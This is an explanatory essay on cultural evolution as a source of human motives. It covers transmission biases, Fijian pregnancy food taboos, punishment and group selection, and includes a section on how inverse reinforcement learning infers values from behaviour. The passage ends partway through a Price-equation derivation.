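# Cultural evolution as a source of human values

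## Three sources of human motives

Cultural evolution is the change over time in the skills, beliefs, rules and values that people learn from one another. Researchers such as Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich hold that some of these spread and others die out much as biological traits do, because people differ in what they hold, pass it on, and adopt some versions more than others. On this view, culture is a source of what people want, alongside genes and personal experience. The theory was first developed to explain human behaviour. It now also matters to engineers whose AI systems infer people's values from their behaviour, since much of that behaviour follows rules learned from others.

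### What selection favoured and what a person wants

Most newborn mammals, including humans, like sweetness, and show it in their faces and in how they suck. Armitage, Iatridi and colleagues (2025), in *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits*, give the usual evolutionary explanation that the liking draws children to breast milk and fruit, whose sugar is a quick and safe source of energy for a growing body. On this account, selection favoured the trait because ancestors with a sweet tooth ate better and left more descendants, but the child wants the sweet food rather than these effects.

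Once refined sugar became cheap, satisfying the taste for sweetness no longer reliably helped people survive and reproduce. An appetite that was useful when ripe fruit was rare is now constantly active and, according to *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, a 2026 review, contributes to obesity and diabetes. Diet drinks are a clearer case. They taste sweet but provide almost no energy, and people who know this still buy them. If their goal were energy or descendants, this knowledge would put them off. The history of selection explains why people want sweetness, but it is not part of what they want.

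Such explanations concern why a species has a trait, not why one person has more of it than another. Some people like sweetness less the stronger it gets, and the earlier twin studies that Armitage and colleagues review attribute between 27% and 49% of the variation in liking for a sugar solution to genetic differences. In *Culture Is Essential*, the opening of their 2005 book *Not by Genes Alone*, Richerson and Boyd point out that such figures do not show whether selection shaped the trait.

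### Genes, learning and culture

In *Selection by consequences*, first published in *Science* in 1981, the psychologist B. F. Skinner (1984) named three processes that shape behaviour by its consequences: natural selection, the reinforcement of an individual's behaviour, and the evolution of cultures. This division has held up better than some of the details of his account.

A gene variant becomes more common when its carriers leave more surviving offspring than other people do. A child inherits genes only once, from two parents, so genetic change takes generations, and large changes take very many. In *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution*, Vallinder notes that our ancestors' brains took two million years to grow from about 500 to 1,350 cubic centimetres.

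Learning changes the behaviour of a single person or animal. A child tries things, repeats what turns out well and drops what turns out badly. The variants are her own responses, and she retains what she learns in her own nervous system. The process takes anything from seconds to decades and ends when she dies. Learning can reverse an inborn liking, as when people come to dislike a food whose taste they associate with an illness. But genes still determine much of what counts as a good outcome. Many plants contain poisons that natural selection has made taste bitter to plant-eating animals, so the animals learn to avoid those plants.

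The third process, cultural evolution, needs a population. Willow bark is also bitter, but people swallow it because it contains a medicinal compound. Their sense of taste did not have to change. In Richerson and Boyd's account, an observant healer discovered the cure long ago, and the belief then spread from person to person. Beliefs vary between people, and the versions that persist are the ones people learn, remember and pass on. Cultural change can be very fast because people learn from friends, teachers and books as well as from parents. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites the 66 years between the first powered flight and the moon landing. Change can also be slow, and a rule may last for generations after the conditions that made it useful have disappeared.

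Richerson and Boyd define culture as information that affects behaviour and that people acquire from others of their species by teaching, imitation or other social means. This information includes values and attitudes as well as facts. Most of it is stored in individual minds, so "a culture" is largely shorthand for what many members of a group have learned. A cultural variant is a belief, practice, rule or value that people learn from one another and that has competing versions. A social norm is a rule of behaviour that members of a group follow, expect of one another and enforce. Some cultural variants are also norms, such as the rule that a man must answer an insult. The belief that willow bark relieves pain is not a norm, because nobody minds if a neighbour doesn't take it for a headache.

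Richerson and Boyd open their book with that rule. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen had used it to explain why the American South is more violent than the North. In the rural and small-town South, murder rates are high for arguments between acquaintances but not for killings during other crimes. Nisbett and Cohen ran an experiment at the University of Michigan in which a confederate bumped into some of the participants and insulted them. Each participant then met a very large football player who was walking down the middle of a narrow hall and had been told not to give way. Northerners stepped aside at six feet, insulted or not. Southerners stepped aside at nine feet if they had not been insulted and at three feet if they had. In a similar experiment, insulted Southerners also showed much bigger jumps in cortisol and testosterone.

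Nisbett and Cohen trace the difference to the Scots-Irish herders who settled much of the South. Livestock is easy to steal, the law was far away, and a reputation for violence deterred thieves. If they are right, the norm spread because it protected herds. Here again the selected effect differs from the personal goal, since the man in the hallway has no herd to protect. The hallway result is decent evidence that the two groups react differently to the same insult. The historical explanation is more of an inference. It rests mainly on the fact that white homicide rates in the South are highest in poor, thinly settled regions where the state was historically weak, not in the old plantation districts. Both groups of settlers came mostly from the British Isles and nearby parts of Europe, so a genetic explanation is unlikely but not ruled out.

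Scholars dispute how literally to take the word "selection". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007, revised 2023) reports Joseph Fracchia and Richard Lewontin's objection that nothing in culture corresponds to biological reproduction or natural selection, and that the analogy leaves out social power and the particular histories of groups. Elliott Sober raised a related worry that if what people pick up depends on their dispositions, and these depend on their culture and its history, an explanation based on selection may add little to ordinary social science.

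Part of the answer is that the theory requires less than its critics think. Few researchers in the field rely on memes, Richard Dawkins's 1976 term for cultural units that copy themselves faithfully, as genes do. Vallinder describes a hunter who sets the length of his arrows by averaging those of the three most successful hunters he knows. He has still inherited something from them, even though he hasn't copied any one hunter's arrow. For a theory of motives, it is enough that values vary, that people adopt them from others, and that some consistently spread further than others.

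Richerson and Boyd also make the bolder claim that culture is an *ultimate* cause of behaviour. Biologists call the mechanism that triggers a behaviour its proximate cause. For example, shorter days change a bird's hormones, and it flies south. The ultimate cause is the selection that built the mechanism, in this case the survival of birds that left before winter. Many evolutionary social scientists count culture as merely proximate. In their view, genes built the mechanisms of learning, these mechanisms determine what people learn, and harmful outcomes occur when the mechanisms misfire in a modern setting, as the sweet tooth does. Richerson and Boyd reply that what a person has learned also affects whether others later learn from him. Beliefs that bring prestige and money in modern societies may lead people to have fewer children, but they still spread because others imitate the prestigious.

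This example does not decide the matter, because a defender of the genes-first view can say that people evolved to seek status and that in a modern economy pursuing it happens to mean having fewer children. But that view does not explain why one society gives prestige for a long education and another for having many sons, and it is hard to see how to explain this without the history of the cultural variants.

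The first question is whether culture creates new motives or only new ways to satisfy old ones. The patient who takes willow bark already wanted to get well, and culture gave him a means. The insulted man may be different, because he may have come to want honour for itself. Or he too may be using a means, since he wants respect as anyone would and expects contempt if he backs down.

### From Darwin to Henrich

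In *The Descent of Man* (1871; second edition 1874), Darwin asked how self-sacrifice could become common within a tribe when the bravest men die more often and leave fewer children. Part of his answer was praise and blame. A man with no deep instinct for sacrifice might still risk his life for glory, and his example would excite the same wish in others, so he might do "far more good to his tribe than by begetting offspring" who inherited his character. Here the motive spreads by imitation. Darwin added that a tribe with many such members would defeat most others, an idea that survives in the modern theory of competition between groups. But he did not clearly distinguish between genes and culture, because he thought that habits practised over many generations probably became hereditary.

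The social sciences largely ignored the idea until the psychologist Donald Campbell took it up in the 1960s. Two geneticists at Stanford, Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, developed the mathematics. *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* (Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues, including Feldman, 2024) recounts that they were prompted by public claims about the genetic determination of intelligence. If parents hand on habits as well as genes, a resemblance between parent and child does not prove genetic inheritance. In their first models, from 1973, and their book *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (1981), the two geneticists treated a trait as something a person could get from parents or from others in the group, and worked out how that mixture affects a whole population.

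Boyd and Richerson came from outside genetics; Boyd had been forecasting electricity demand for the state of California. They hoped to spend 1977 with the biologist E. O. Wilson's group at Harvard. Richerson recalls in *Historicizing the liberal antiracism of Cultural Evolution*, a history of the field, that Wilson told them his lab was full, so they sat in on Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's seminar instead. Richerson says he and Boyd had a substantive disagreement with Wilson because they saw genes and culture as roughly equal processes, each influencing the other. Their *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985) added more psychology to the models, with learners who adjust what they have learned before passing it on and are selective about what and whom they copy.

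Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) brought the theory to a wide audience and argued that people depend on culture to survive. Vallinder retells one of Henrich's examples. In 1860 a party of explorers ran out of food in the Australian interior, and a local Aboriginal group gave them bread made from a plant called nardoo. The explorers found the plant, pounded the seeds and baked the bread themselves, but they grew weaker on it until some of them starved. Nardoo is indigestible and mildly toxic without an elaborate preparation that they had never learned. Anyone in their position would do well to copy the whole procedure, including the steps that seem pointless. A willingness to copy others without understanding why helps people learn recipes, and it would lead them to adopt norms just as easily.

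### Inferring values from behaviour

A value learner is an AI system that estimates what people value from evidence such as their behaviour, and acts on the estimate. The appeal is that nobody has to write down human values in advance. *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) lists three requirements for such a system: its purpose is to realise human values, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from people's choices.

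The main method is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. In chess, the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and a program can play against itself until it finds the moves that bring the highest reward. Formally, the goal is to find the way of acting that maximises the expected value of r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and β, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

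Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), reversed reinforcement learning by estimating a reward function from behaviour. The algorithm takes a record of situations and what somebody did in each, then looks for a reward function under which that behaviour would make sense, usually with some allowance for noise. A machine can then pursue the estimated reward in situations that the record never covered. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application, at Google Maps. It used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery against each other, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

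Many reward functions fit the same record of behaviour. A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since it makes no action better than another. Ng and Russell therefore preferred reward functions that set the observed behaviour as far as possible above the alternatives. Armstrong and Mindermann, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), showed that once the observer allows that people may be irrational, their behaviour is compatible with any reward function, and only further assumptions, some of them normative, can narrow the choice.

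Before collecting any data, an observer has to decide whose goals the behaviour expresses. Suppose the observer watches foragers eat all the ripe fruit they can find. A reward for sweetness predicts this, and so does a reward for calories or for descendants. Sweetness is the foragers' goal and descendants are what selection favoured, but the foragers' behaviour cannot distinguish the two in a forest where everything sweet also supplies calories. Ng and Russell wrote of finding the reward function "being optimized by a natural system", but that system could be a person, a lineage or a tribe, and the algorithm cannot determine which.

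Norms make it harder to choose among the rewards that could explain a person's behaviour. The insulted Southerner's walk down the hall fits a reward for honour, a reward for other people's good opinion, and a reward for whatever keeps thieves away from cattle. Inverse reinforcement learning, as usually practised, attributes the behaviour to the man and assigns one score to each outcome. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that such a score captures a person's preferences but not the more basic reward from which they partly grew, and that it ignores how people value one thing for the sake of another. An inborn taste and a code learned in childhood can therefore look alike in the estimate. The second question is whether a machine should treat them alike. If culture does instil motives of its own, they could be the person's values, with the same claim on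 the machine as his others, or they could be rules from his society that he might reject on reflection.

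## How values pass from person to person

Children have to infer people's values from what those people do and say, and choose whom to imitate and in what respect. If every child imitated an adult picked at random, a norm held by 70% of adults would pass to about 70% of the next generation, and only chance would change that share. Boyd and Richerson's theory is largely about how real learners depart from random copying.

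### Copying the majority

Conformist bias is a tendency to adopt the most common variant more often than its frequency alone would predict. *Model 5*, part of an online tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, works through Boyd and Richerson's 1985 model of this bias step by step. In the model, everybody holds either norm A or norm B, and each learner looks at three people chosen at random. If all three hold A, the learner adopts it. If two hold A, an unbiased learner adopts it with probability 2/3 and a conformist with probability 2/3 + D/3, where D runs from 0 to 1 and measures the strength of the bias. If only one holds A, an unbiased learner adopts it with probability 1/3 and a conformist with probability 1/3 − D/3.

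Let p be the share of people who hold A. A learner meets three holders of A with probability p³, exactly two with probability 3p²(1−p), and exactly one with probability 3p(1−p)². Multiplying each of these by the matching chance of adoption and adding the results gives the share in the next generation:

p' = p + Dp(1−p)(2p−1)

The factor 2p−1 is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below, so in this calculation the majority grows and the minority shrinks, whatever the norm requires. With D = 0.3, a norm at 70% rises to about 72.5% in one generation. An exactly even split would not change, but even the smallest majority would grow. In simulations with complete conformity, a norm that starts at 55% nearly always takes over, and one that starts at 45% nearly always dies out.

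People may follow a majority because they treat popularity as a sign of worth or because they want to avoid looking deviant. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, separate these two reasons and complain that much of the experimental work, including Solomon Asch's studies of easy perceptual judgements, mixes them. The difference matters for values because someone who goes along to avoid looking deviant may keep his own opinion and return to it when alone, whereas someone who takes the majority's view as evidence has changed his mind.

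### Copying the successful and the admired

A learner can also pay attention to how well people are doing. Suppose she compares herself with one other person, chosen at random. If the two hold different norms, she switches with a probability that starts at one half and rises or falls with the difference in their payoffs. People who hold B meet people who hold A exactly as often as the reverse, so without a payoff difference the switches cancel out. With one, the share changes to

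p' = p + βp(1−p)(π_A − π_B)

where π_A and π_B are the average payoffs of the two norms' holders and β measures how strongly learners respond to the difference. This is success bias. The payoff can be money, meat or anything else that learners notice, and it need not come from the norm. As *Model 4*, another part of the tutorial, points out, a demonstrator's success may have nothing to do with the traits that others copy from him.

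A newcomer often cannot tell who is good at something, but she can see whom others listen to. The tendency to copy people whom others admire is called prestige bias. Maciej Chudek, Joseph Henrich and colleagues tested for it in 2012 with three- and four-year-olds. The children saw bystanders watch one adult for ten seconds and ignore another. When the two adults then made different choices, the odds that a child would learn from the watched adult were more than twice the odds for the ignored one. In a second experiment, the bystanders watched one adult while she used objects. The children then tended to copy how she used other objects, but not her taste in food. Their odds of copying her use of objects were almost five times as high as for the ignored adult. When the bystanders had instead watched an adult talk about food, the children tended to copy her taste in food but not how she used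 objects.

These results show that ten seconds of other people's attention can sway a small child's preferences, at least briefly. They are also in slight tension with a stronger claim in the theory, that people copy those they admire in all respects. In the *Electronic Supplementary Information (ESM) for the Evolution of Cultural Adaptations*, Joseph and Natalie Henrich (2010) imagine a youth who wants to hunt as well as the best hunter he knows. He can't tell whether the man succeeds because of his arrows, his early rising, his prayers or his taste for carrots, so he does best to copy as much as he can. Joseph Henrich extends this to "their goals and motivations, since these may be linked to their success" in a passage from *The Secret of Our Success* quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*. If he is right, a learner who only wants to hunt well might also adopt some of the hunter's other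 goals.

The best laboratory support comes from experiments on overimitation, in which an adult opens a puzzle box with a series of pushes and taps, some of them useless. According to an extract from Henrich's book in the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*, children and adults copy the useless steps even when they are alone and even after the experimenter has told them not to. They copy more when the person demonstrating is older and more prestigious. But these experiments show people copying actions, which is very different from adopting a goal in life. The reviewer at Slate Star Codex also reasonably doubts that prestige works so well in general. If it did, campaigns in which celebrities tell schoolchildren not to take drugs should succeed far more often than they do.

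### A norm that does not pay

The two equations can pull in opposite directions. Take a norm of sharing food that costs each holder 0.05, with β = 1. Success bias alone changes the norm's share by −0.05p(1−p) per generation, so it slowly disappears. If people are also conformists with D = 0.3, and the two effects simply add up, the change is

p' − p = p(1−p)[0.3(2p−1) − 0.05]

The sharing norm spreads when more than 7/12 of people, or about 58%, already follow it. In a village where half the people share their food, the proportion who share falls by 1.25 percentage points in the next generation. Where 80% share, it rises by about two points. Two villages where sharing is equally disadvantageous and people have the same psychology can therefore end up with opposite norms if they start on different sides of the threshold. In one of them, everyone follows a rule that leaves them worse off than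 a neighbour who ignored it. If people copy the wish to share as well as the habit, culture can maintain a motive that does not benefit the person who has it.

The result does not explain how the norm first got past 58%, which might take luck in a small village or an earlier period when sharing benefited the sharer. The result also holds only if the norm's cost is low. The threshold for a norm with cost c is ½ + βc/(2D), so with the same β and D, a norm with a cost of 0.3 or more would decline however many people held it.

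Henrich and Boyd are more pessimistic about conformity than this example suggests. They combine the two biases in one equation, with weight 1−α on payoffs and α on conformity, and find that conformity alone can sustain costly cooperation only if α is above one half. They think this very unlikely, because people that conformist would never take up anything new. Part of the disagreement comes from scaling. Their β divides each payoff difference by the largest one possible, so if the cost of cooperating is the only difference, even a tiny cost counts as 1, whereas in the village example it counts as 0.05. How much people notice when a neighbour does slightly better is an empirical question. Henrich and Boyd's solution is punishment, which shrinks the payoff difference until weak conformity is enough to sustain cooperation.

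### Costly displays of commitment

People can recommend things they don't believe in, so a learner who trusted every admired speaker would be easy to exploit. In *The evolution of costly displays, cooperation, and religion* (2009), Henrich argues that learners protect themselves by looking for actions that would be against the speaker's interests if he did not mean what he said. For example, a neighbour might say that a strange mushroom is good to eat and then eat it, or a priest might preach that God matters more than family and never marry. Onlookers become more likely to adopt the belief because the speaker's conduct would make little sense without it.

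Henrich uses the term "credibility-enhancing displays" for actions that people would be unlikely to take unless they held the beliefs they profess. Sacrifices such as a fast or a vow of poverty win converts to a religion in this way, even though they make its followers look worse off and people tend to copy those who look successful (success bias). In Henrich's mathematical model, a belief and a practice that demands sacrifice can, under some conditions, sustain each other indefinitely. The belief leads people to perform the practice, and their performance convinces the next generation.

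Signalling theory explains the same rituals differently. On that view, a man who fasts or scars himself proves his loyalty, and the group gives him trust, help and perhaps a wife in return, so he doesn't really lose by it overall. The two accounts are compatible, but signalling theory explains why an onlooker comes to trust the performer, while the theory of credibility-enhancing displays explains why she adopts his belief and the values that come with it.

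### Copying people who are not one's parents

If children learned norms only from their parents, a norm that led people to have fewer children would become rarer, just as a gene with that effect does. When children also learn from other people, such a norm can spread if it makes its holders more influential. *Model 6*, from the same tutorial, covers the general case in which learning from parents and learning from peers favour opposite variants.

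A norm can spread even when its holders have fewer children, if enough young people copy it from adults outside their family. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10% of adults hold a norm of putting career before family, and that they have 20% fewer children than everyone else. Among young people who take after their parents, about 8.2% will hold the norm. But its holders have good jobs and visible lives, so suppose that young people who look outside the family are one and a half times as likely to copy them as to copy anyone else. About 14.3% of this group will hold it. If half the young learn in each way, the norm will rise from 10% to 11.2% in one generation. If these rates stay the same, it will keep rising until everyone holds it.

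Henrich and Boyd argue, in the case of conformity and cooperation, that natural selection can preserve shortcuts for learning from others even if they sometimes cause harm, because selection depends on their average results. People use the same shortcuts to decide what to eat, how to hunt and whom to marry, where the shortcuts mostly help. Telling the harmful cases from the helpful ones would be difficult and take extra effort, so the harm persists as a side effect.

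Richerson and Boyd's main real-world example is the fall in modern birth rates, which they attribute to people imitating the prestigious. This is plausible, but there are other strong explanations. When fewer infants die, parents need fewer births to have the same number of surviving children. Children cost more to raise when they go to school instead of working in the fields, and mothers give up more income by staying home when women can earn wages. Contraception makes it easier for parents to limit births for any of these reasons. None of these explanations depends on prestige, and the first does not even require people to want smaller families.

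Some historical evidence for social learning comes from the Princeton European Fertility Project, which mapped the decline in European birth rates province by province. In places that shared a language and culture, birth rates tended to start falling at about the same time, even when the local economies differed. This suggests that something spread by word of mouth, perhaps admiration for small families, or just the news that limiting births was possible and that respectable people did it.

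### Food taboos in Fiji

*The evolution of cultural adaptations* (Henrich and Henrich, 2010) describes the best-documented case of a practice that helps the people who follow it. The research took place in three villages on the Fijian island of Yasawa, where people get most of their protein from reef fish. Some of these fish carry ciguatera, a toxin that builds up along the food chain and is worst in large predators. Of 60 adults chosen at random, 58% had suffered fish poisoning at least once. The worst symptoms lasted about a week, and some went on for a month. The toxin can harm a foetus and reach an infant through breast milk.

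Pregnant women on Yasawa do not eat moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark or sea turtle. When researchers asked women about a checklist of 17 foods, at least 87% named each of these as taboo, and far fewer said so of any other food on the list. Avoiding them is a sacrifice, since villagers prize turtle and moray eel, and the forbidden species made up 17% of the recorded spear-fishing catch by weight.

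The taboo seems to protect women from fish poisoning. From 75 women's accounts of 269 pregnancies, Henrich and Henrich calculated that a woman had a 7% chance of fish poisoning in an ordinary year of adult life. The annual rate was just under 5% in the last 28 weeks of pregnancy, about 30% lower, and 2.7% during breastfeeding, about 60% lower. They looked separately at the last 28 weeks because many women find all fish disgusting in early pregnancy, which would protect them even without the taboo. Nearly all nursing mothers reported craving fish, so a loss of appetite can't explain the low rate during breastfeeding. Henrich and Henrich acknowledge that the comparison relies on memory and that women may be more careful in other ways while pregnant or breastfeeding. They could not compare women who kept the taboo with women who broke it, because almost everyone kept it.

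The case is interesting for a theory of motives because the women could say little about the reason for the taboo. Some said shark would give the baby rough skin, or moray eel would give it smelly joints. Many did not know what would happen, and a few said nothing would. For most of the forbidden species, the researchers found no stories of a pregnant woman who had eaten one and suffered for it. Yet most women said the community would be angry with anyone who broke the rule, and would scold her. Henrich and Henrich conclude that women learn the taboo first and pick up the explanations later.

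In Henrich and Henrich's study of Fijian food taboos during pregnancy and breastfeeding, fewer than 5% of women mentioned learning any of the taboos from experience. Across the villages, 77% named their mothers as a source and 61% their grandmothers. In two neighbouring villages, almost a third also named elders outside the close family, and almost a quarter named *yalewa vuku*, "wise women" with a reputation for knowing about medicine and childbirth. People largely agreed on who the wise women were, which is what we would expect from prestige bias. One woman received 60 nominations, nearly twice as many as the next. Henrich and Henrich argue that when a good rule is already common, most learners can take it from their families, and a few who check with an expert are enough to stop errors from building up.

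In the third village, Bukama, nobody named a wise woman and only 8% named elders, but the taboos on the toxic fish were just as strong. A resort hotel opened on Bukama's land in 1992 and employs about three quarters of the adults. Henrich and Henrich suggest that prestige there has shifted to people who do well in business, and they expect the taboos to drift over the next few generations. Nobody has checked this prediction yet, but Bukama shows that mothers and grandmothers can maintain a useful rule for some time without prestige reinforcing it.

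Fiji's food taboos may also be unusually beneficial. *Food taboo practices among pregnant women in Deder town, Eastern Ethiopia, 2024* cites many studies from Asia and Africa in which pregnancy taboos forbid milk, eggs, fruit and other nutritious food, leaving mothers and babies worse nourished. When people follow food rules without knowing the reasons for them, harmful rules spread as well as helpful ones.

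### New goals or new means

The anthropologist Manvir Singh emphasizes what learners think of a norm itself, more than who holds it or how many people do. In his theory of *subjective selection*, people invent, adjust and keep practices they think serve goals they already have, whether or not the practices work. Farmers who want rain may keep a rain ritual for centuries because it looks effective and nobody can easily show otherwise. Rules develop in a similar way, as people support the ones that suit them and the powerful have more influence. On this view, culture mostly gives people ways to pursue their existing goals and adds few new ones.

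The Fijian taboo can be explained by a goal women already have. A pregnant woman wants a healthy baby, people she trusts tell her that certain fish are dangerous, and she avoids them. Some women expected no harm, but Henrich and Henrich also report general agreement that the forbidden foods damage the child's health, with disagreement only about how. If that better describes what the women think, they follow the taboo to protect their babies, with only a vague idea of how the foods cause harm.

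Manioc processing is harder to explain by subjective selection. Bitter varieties of this root contain cyanide, and Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon spend about a quarter of their day scraping, grating, washing and resting it. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents the immediate symptoms, so a woman who judged by the results she could see would stop there, and her family would fall ill years later without knowing why. People cannot select a practice for a benefit they don't notice. Manioc's spread to Africa is a rough test of this. The Portuguese took it to West Africa in the early seventeenth century without the Amazonian methods, and Henrich reports that chronic cyanide poisoning is still a serious health problem in Africa. A defender of subjective selection can reply that trusting one's grandmother is itself a sensible way to pursue one's goals. That is fair, but it means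 accepting Henrich's claim that learners often judge the teacher rather than the practice.

In *Explaining Culture* (1996) and elsewhere, the anthropologist Dan Sperber argues that learners reconstruct beliefs rather than copy them, working from scraps of evidence and filling in the rest with their own assumptions. Human minds are similar, so the reconstructions drift towards similar forms, which he calls attractors. A tradition can therefore stay stable even though nobody copies it accurately. The avoidance of harmless foods on the Fijian checklist looks like an example. About a fifth of pregnant women also avoided freshwater eels, which are not toxic but which villagers see as similar to morays, and 37% avoided octopus, which villagers could not agree to call a fish. The women who avoided freshwater eels agreed less with the consensus about other foods (87% against 93%), as one would expect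 if they had heard less and guessed more.

Henrich and Boyd (2002) show mathematically that a population can preserve a tradition accurately even if individuals copy poorly and attractors are strong. They also show that when there are several strong attractors, even weak selective copying decides which of them the population settles on. Revenge and forgiveness may both come easily to human beings, and this shared psychology would explain why so many societies have a version of each. It would not explain why one village honours avengers while the next honours peacemakers, but selective copying could.

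Whether people also acquire new goals this way is a separate question, and the clearest evidence again involves food. Babies are wary of unfamiliar plants. In an experiment by Annie Wertz and Karen Wynn, which Slate Star Codex quotes from Henrich's book, infants of eight to eighteen months saw an adult eat fruit from a plant and fruit-like objects from an artificial stand. More than 75% then chose the fruit from the plant. When the adult instead put both behind her ears, the infants had no preference. The infants who saw her eat had learned what was safe to eat, which is a new way to reach a goal they already had.

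People can learn to like chili peppers, even though the active ingredient triggers a pain channel and babies and most other mammals avoid it. The psychologist Paul Rozin found that children in the Mexican highlands come to like chili gradually and without pressure, and Henrich adds that they want to be like the people they admire. Subjective selection can explain why a child starts eating chili, since the child wants to belong and eating it helps. But an adult who puts chili on his supper when he is alone does it because he likes the burn, not to impress anyone. A sceptic can still say that he is seeking pleasure, as he always was, and that culture has only changed what gives it to him. That argument is harder to make about a norm such as sharing meat, which often brings no pleasure to the person who follows it.

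## How competition between groups selects norms

In the example of the two villages, conformity preserved a sharing norm only because sharing required little sacrifice. Many real norms require more than giving up a portion of food, and some require men to fight for strangers. For such norms to last, people who break them must usually end up worse off than people who keep them.

### Punishment can stabilise almost any norm

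Suppose a person gives up c by keeping a norm, and would lose h by breaking it if everybody in the group punished him. If only a share q of the group punishes, he loses qh, so he does better by keeping the norm whenever qh is greater than c. If c is 0.3 and h is 1, people do better by keeping the norm when more than 30% of the group are ready to punish, and by breaking it when fewer are.

This inequality does not depend on what the norm requires. The norm could forbid stealing grain or wearing a certain kind of hat. Boyd and Richerson drew this conclusion in 1992 and put it in the title of their paper, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. The main requirement is that punishing does little harm to the punisher and a lot of harm to the person punished. In game theory, an equilibrium is a state in which nobody gains if they alone change their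 behaviour. Punishment creates many equilibria, and historical accidents can leave neighbouring groups in different ones.

But punishing offenders takes time and may provoke revenge, so a villager who keeps the norm and leaves the punishing to others does slightly better than those who punish. Economists call him a second-order free rider. Henrich and Boyd write that punishers provide a public good that other cooperators can exploit. In their solution, punishers have little to do when nearly everyone complies, so their disadvantage is small enough for a weak conformist bias to outweigh it. Another possible solution is that people also disapprove of those who fail to punish.

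The best field evidence comes from the Turkana, who herd livestock in northern Kenya and have no central authority. In *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare* (2011), Mathew and Boyd studied a representative sample of 88 recent Turkana raids. The raiding parties had several hundred warriors, who were not kin and did not deal with one another daily. Some men deserted or hung back, and their communities beat and fined them for it.

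The Turkana punish cowards with beatings and fines. To find out why people are willing to do the punishing, Mathew (2017), in *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, studied what Turkana adults think of people who punish and people who don't. A man's age mates, a close group born within four to seven years of one another, are responsible for punishing him. Mathew described an imaginary warrior who sees another man act as a coward on a raid, and varied how the warrior responded. Participants then said, among other things, whether the warrior had done wrong and whether they would criticise him or refuse him help. They disapproved much more of a warrior who let the coward off than of one who punished him properly.

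They were harsher still towards a warrior who punished too severely or who punished an innocent man. They also tended to think it wrong for one man to punish without consulting others, or for people outside the responsible group to punish. This matters for Boyd and Richerson's argument because a group in which anyone may punish anything could easily collapse into feuding. The experiment was small, with 60 or 70 people judging each set of stories about cowardice, and it measured attitudes. Mathew found no reported case in which the Turkana had directly punished somebody for failing to punish. Such failures may be rare or hard to spot, or a worse reputation may be enough to prevent them.

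### How norms spread between groups

Cultural group selection occurs when a norm spreads because it helps the groups that hold it grow, survive, attract migrants or be imitated more than other groups. In *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation*, Richerson, Baldini and colleagues (2016) describe three ways this can happen.

Norms spread most directly when one group outgrows or conquers another. A conquered group's norms can disappear even if its members survive. The Comanche took captives as slaves, and within one or two generations the captives and their descendants had become Comanche. Groups can also grow peacefully. Michael Hout and colleagues found that differences in birth rates, more than conversions, explained which Protestant churches in the United States expanded during the twentieth century.

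People can also move between groups. If one community settles quarrels fairly and its neighbour has many feuds, families will tend to move to the fairer community, and their children will grow up with its rules. The feuding community's leaders may then adopt those rules to avoid losing more people.

The third route is imitation, which can spread norms without migration or deaths. British firms made the first synthetic dyes, but German firms persuaded their provincial governments to support university chemists, hired the chemists' students and set up the first industrial research laboratories. By 1900 the German firms dominated the world market. British and American firms and governments later copied this way of organising research, though on a large scale only after the Second World War. One reason for such delays is that outsiders can see a group is rich but not which of its rules made it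 rich. Another is that many rules are useless to a person who adopts them alone. For example, a herder who stops stealing from strangers gains nothing if they keep stealing from him.

Conquest spreads norms slowly. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) used ethnographers' records from New Guinea to estimate how often groups disappeared, either because their members died or because they scattered and joined the victors. They calculated that at those rates, a norm that helped groups survive would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most groups.

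A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose that in each generation of 25 years, a tenth of the groups without the norm break up, all the groups with it survive, and the surviving groups fill the empty places in proportion to their numbers. The norm then takes about 42 generations, a little over 1,000 years, to spread from 10% of groups to 90%. If a fifth of the groups without it break up each generation, it takes about 20 generations, or 500 years. Real groups with good norms also lose wars, so both calculations overstate how fast the norm would spread.

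This pace would fit the growth of states over the past ten thousand years, but it is far too slow to explain the fall in birth rates or any other change within a lifetime. Imitation could spread norms much faster, and Boyd and Richerson published a model of this in 2002. Where a norm did spread by conquest, though, the conditions in which it helped groups win may have vanished before most people held it.

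### When a costly norm can spread

So far we have assumed that punishment makes the norm worth keeping. Biologists usually start from a harder case, in which keeping the norm always requires a personal sacrifice that helps everyone in the group. Within each group, people who break the norm then do better than those who keep it. The norm can spread overall only if groups with many compliers do well enough to offset this disadvantage.

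The Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, shows how large the advantage has to be. Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if person i in group j keeps the norm and 0 if he doesn't, and let xⱼ be the share of group j that keeps it. Each person's payoff is

wᵢⱼ = 1 + bxⱼ − cxᵢⱼ

where b is the benefit that everyone in the group would get from full compliance and c is what it costs a person to comply. If people's influence on the next generation is proportional to their payoffs, and learners copy accurately, the change in the overall share p of compliers is given by

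w̄Δp = Cov(wᵢⱼ, xᵢⱼ)

Here w̄ is the average payoff, and the covariance on the right is positive if compliers do better than average across the whole population. Putting the payoff into the covariance gives

w̄Δp = b Cov(xⱼ, xᵢⱼ) − c Var(xᵢⱼ)

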